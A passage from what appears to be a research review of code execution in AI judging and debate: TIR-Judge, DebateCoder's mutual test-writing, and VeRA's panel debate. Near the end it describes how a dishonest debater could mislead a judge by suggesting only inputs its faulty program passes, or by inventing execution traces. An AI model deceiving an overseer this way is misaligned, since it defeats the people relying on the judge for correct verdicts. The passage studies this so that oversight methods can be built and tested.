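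In one example, the instruction was to write a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 uses of the letter O. TIR-Judge used code to count 58 in the first response and 60 in the second, but the second was not all in capitals. It correctly chose the first. Qwen3-8B, working without code, counted 23 in the first and 20 in the second. It then chose the second for supposedly having more, although its own count for that response was lower.

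Some of the gap between TIR-Judge and the untrained Qwen3-8B may come from training that improved the judge's reasoning, rather than from the tool. Xu and colleagues therefore trained another judge on the same data with code execution disabled. The judge with the tool was more accurate on reasoning and on following instructions, while the one without it was slightly better on chat and safety. This comparison isolates the effect of code execution better than the ones in the table, and it is evidence that running code helps on tasks with something to compute.

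Coding errors explain only a little of the untrained judge's difficulty. Untrained Qwen models with the tool made syntax errors in about 5% of cases, compared with 1.2% for TIR-Judge. A program that runs can still test the wrong thing, and training probably helped with that too.

### Two models testing each other's code

In *DebateCoder* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025), two models each write a program for the same problem and revise it using the examples in the problem. Each model then writes an input meant to make the other's program fail. A Python interpreter runs both programs on these inputs, and each model uses the results to revise its code.

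This is a debate only in a loose sense, because no model has to defend a wrong answer and there is no judge. The models exchange inputs without certified correct outputs, so they still have to work out which program is right when the two give different outputs. The system also uses half of the benchmark's tests to decide when to stop and which revisions to keep, and the other half determines the final score.

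The table shows how many of 100 problems each method solved at each of three difficulty levels. DebateCoder paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o-mini, and the paper scores each model's final program separately.

| Model and difficulty | First attempt | One model revising its own code | Debate with a moderator, no test results | DebateCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, introductory | 45 | 57 | 50 | 57 |
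| Claude, interview | 42 | 54 | 45 | 55 |
| Claude, competition | 33 | 35 | 36 | 41 |
| GPT-4o-mini, introductory | 29 | 37 | 38 | 45 |
| GPT-4o-mini, interview | 29 | 43 | 32 | 43 |
| GPT-4o-mini, competition | 16 | 20 | 19 | 20 |

DebateCoder solved between one and 11 more problems than the moderated debate at every level. But a single model revising its own code did as well as DebateCoder in three of the six rows and solved only one problem fewer in a fourth, so the second model's tests often added little to what one model could do alone. With only 100 problems per level, most of these differences could be due to chance.

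One case shows how test results can help. The task was to remove numbers from either end of a list and write down the longest possible strictly increasing sequence. In the moderated debate, the models argued about which program was faster and missed an error in how the code handled its input. In DebateCoder, one model proposed the list 2, 1, 1, 2, whose longest sequence has length one. Running this and another example exposed the error, and the revised program passed most of the tests.

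In the closest comparison to running the system with and without execution, models analyse each other's code directly instead of writing tests for it. This variant did worse than the full system, but it replaces only the test-writing step. The examples used for the first revision and the benchmark tests that determine when the system stops are separate parts, so the comparison doesn't remove execution altogether.

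Most of the improvement came early. On introductory problems, Claude's programs passed an average of 64.6% of the hidden tests at first, 72.6% after revision on the supplied examples and 78.2% after one exchange of tests. Five more rounds raised the average to 79.3%. Chen and colleagues also found that Claude did better with the weaker GPT-4o-mini as its opponent than with a copy of itself. They attribute this to differences in the two models' coding knowledge. A copy may also miss the same inputs.

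### A large gain without a code tool

In a side study for *VeRA*, debate raised precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, from 55.1% to 92.5%. The task was to classify 195 proposed answers, 58 correct and 137 wrong, to 58 hard competition problems. The baseline was a single GPT-5.2 judge. In the debate version, five copies of GPT-5.2 checked each answer and discussed their disagreements for up to five rounds. The system accepted an answer only if at least three copies considered it supported.

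Running code doesn't appear to explain the gain. One copy was assigned to check results numerically or symbolically, but the system's description mentions no code tool. The copies seem to have done their calculations in text, as the single judge did.

| Average over three runs | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (of 137) | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 58) | 27.7 | 21.0 |
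| Precision | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Correct answers accepted | 52.3% | 63.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 73.1% | 87.7% |

The single judge was a weak baseline, only about three points more accurate than rejecting every answer, which would have scored 70.3%. Both systems used GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, so a single judge at a higher setting might have done considerably better.

Debate also used up to 25 model calls per answer, while the single judge used one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the gain reflects this larger budget as well as the exchange of arguments. They didn't test a panel that votes without discussion, but a rough calculation shows how much voting might achieve. The single judge accepted about 18% of wrong answers and 52% of correct ones. If five such judges made independent mistakes and an answer needed three votes, the panel would accept about 4% of wrong answers and 54%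 of correct ones, giving a precision of about 84%.

Voting could therefore account for up to about 29 of the 37 points gained in precision. The real figure is probably lower, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Voting is a less convincing explanation for the rise in correct answers accepted, since the calculated panel gains only two points there and the debate system gained more than 11. The five specialised roles, the longer checking and the discussion could all have contributed, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

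### From lone judges to debate judges

None of these experiments has the same judge see comparable debates with and without program outputs. DebateCoder has no judge, and TIR-Judge has no debaters. The comparison by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues can't measure what a judge would gain from the tool because it gives the tool to the wrong side.

Some findings about judges working alone should also apply to debates. A program counts letters just as accurately in a debate, so code outputs should help most when the dispute depends on something a short program can compute. A model that uses a tool badly on its own will probably also use it badly as a debate judge.

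The size of the gains is much less likely to carry over. A critic may already have pointed out the bug that a run would reveal, which leaves fewer errors for the run to correct. But a critic may also name a failing input that a lone judge would never have tried, which makes running the code more valuable. Which effect is larger depends on how rare the failures are and how well the judge can trace a program by reading it.

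Lone judges also don't face anyone trying to mislead them through the choice of tests. A debater defending a faulty program could suggest only inputs on which it works, just as some consultants quoted only the passages that suited their answer. Each output would be genuine, but a judge who counted the successful runs could become more confident in the wrong verdict. Letting an opponent add one input is a good defence if the opponent can find one on which the program fails.

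Researchers could first run the programs from existing code debates on every input the debaters mentioned, add the outputs to the transcripts and ask the same judges to decide again. They could do the same with consultancies to see whether the outputs help more when there is an opponent. But this would probably underestimate the effect of execution, because the debaters knew that nobody would run the code. If they expected it to be run, a critic would have a reason to look for a specific input that makes the program fail, and a dishonest debater would have less to gain from inventing an execution trace.
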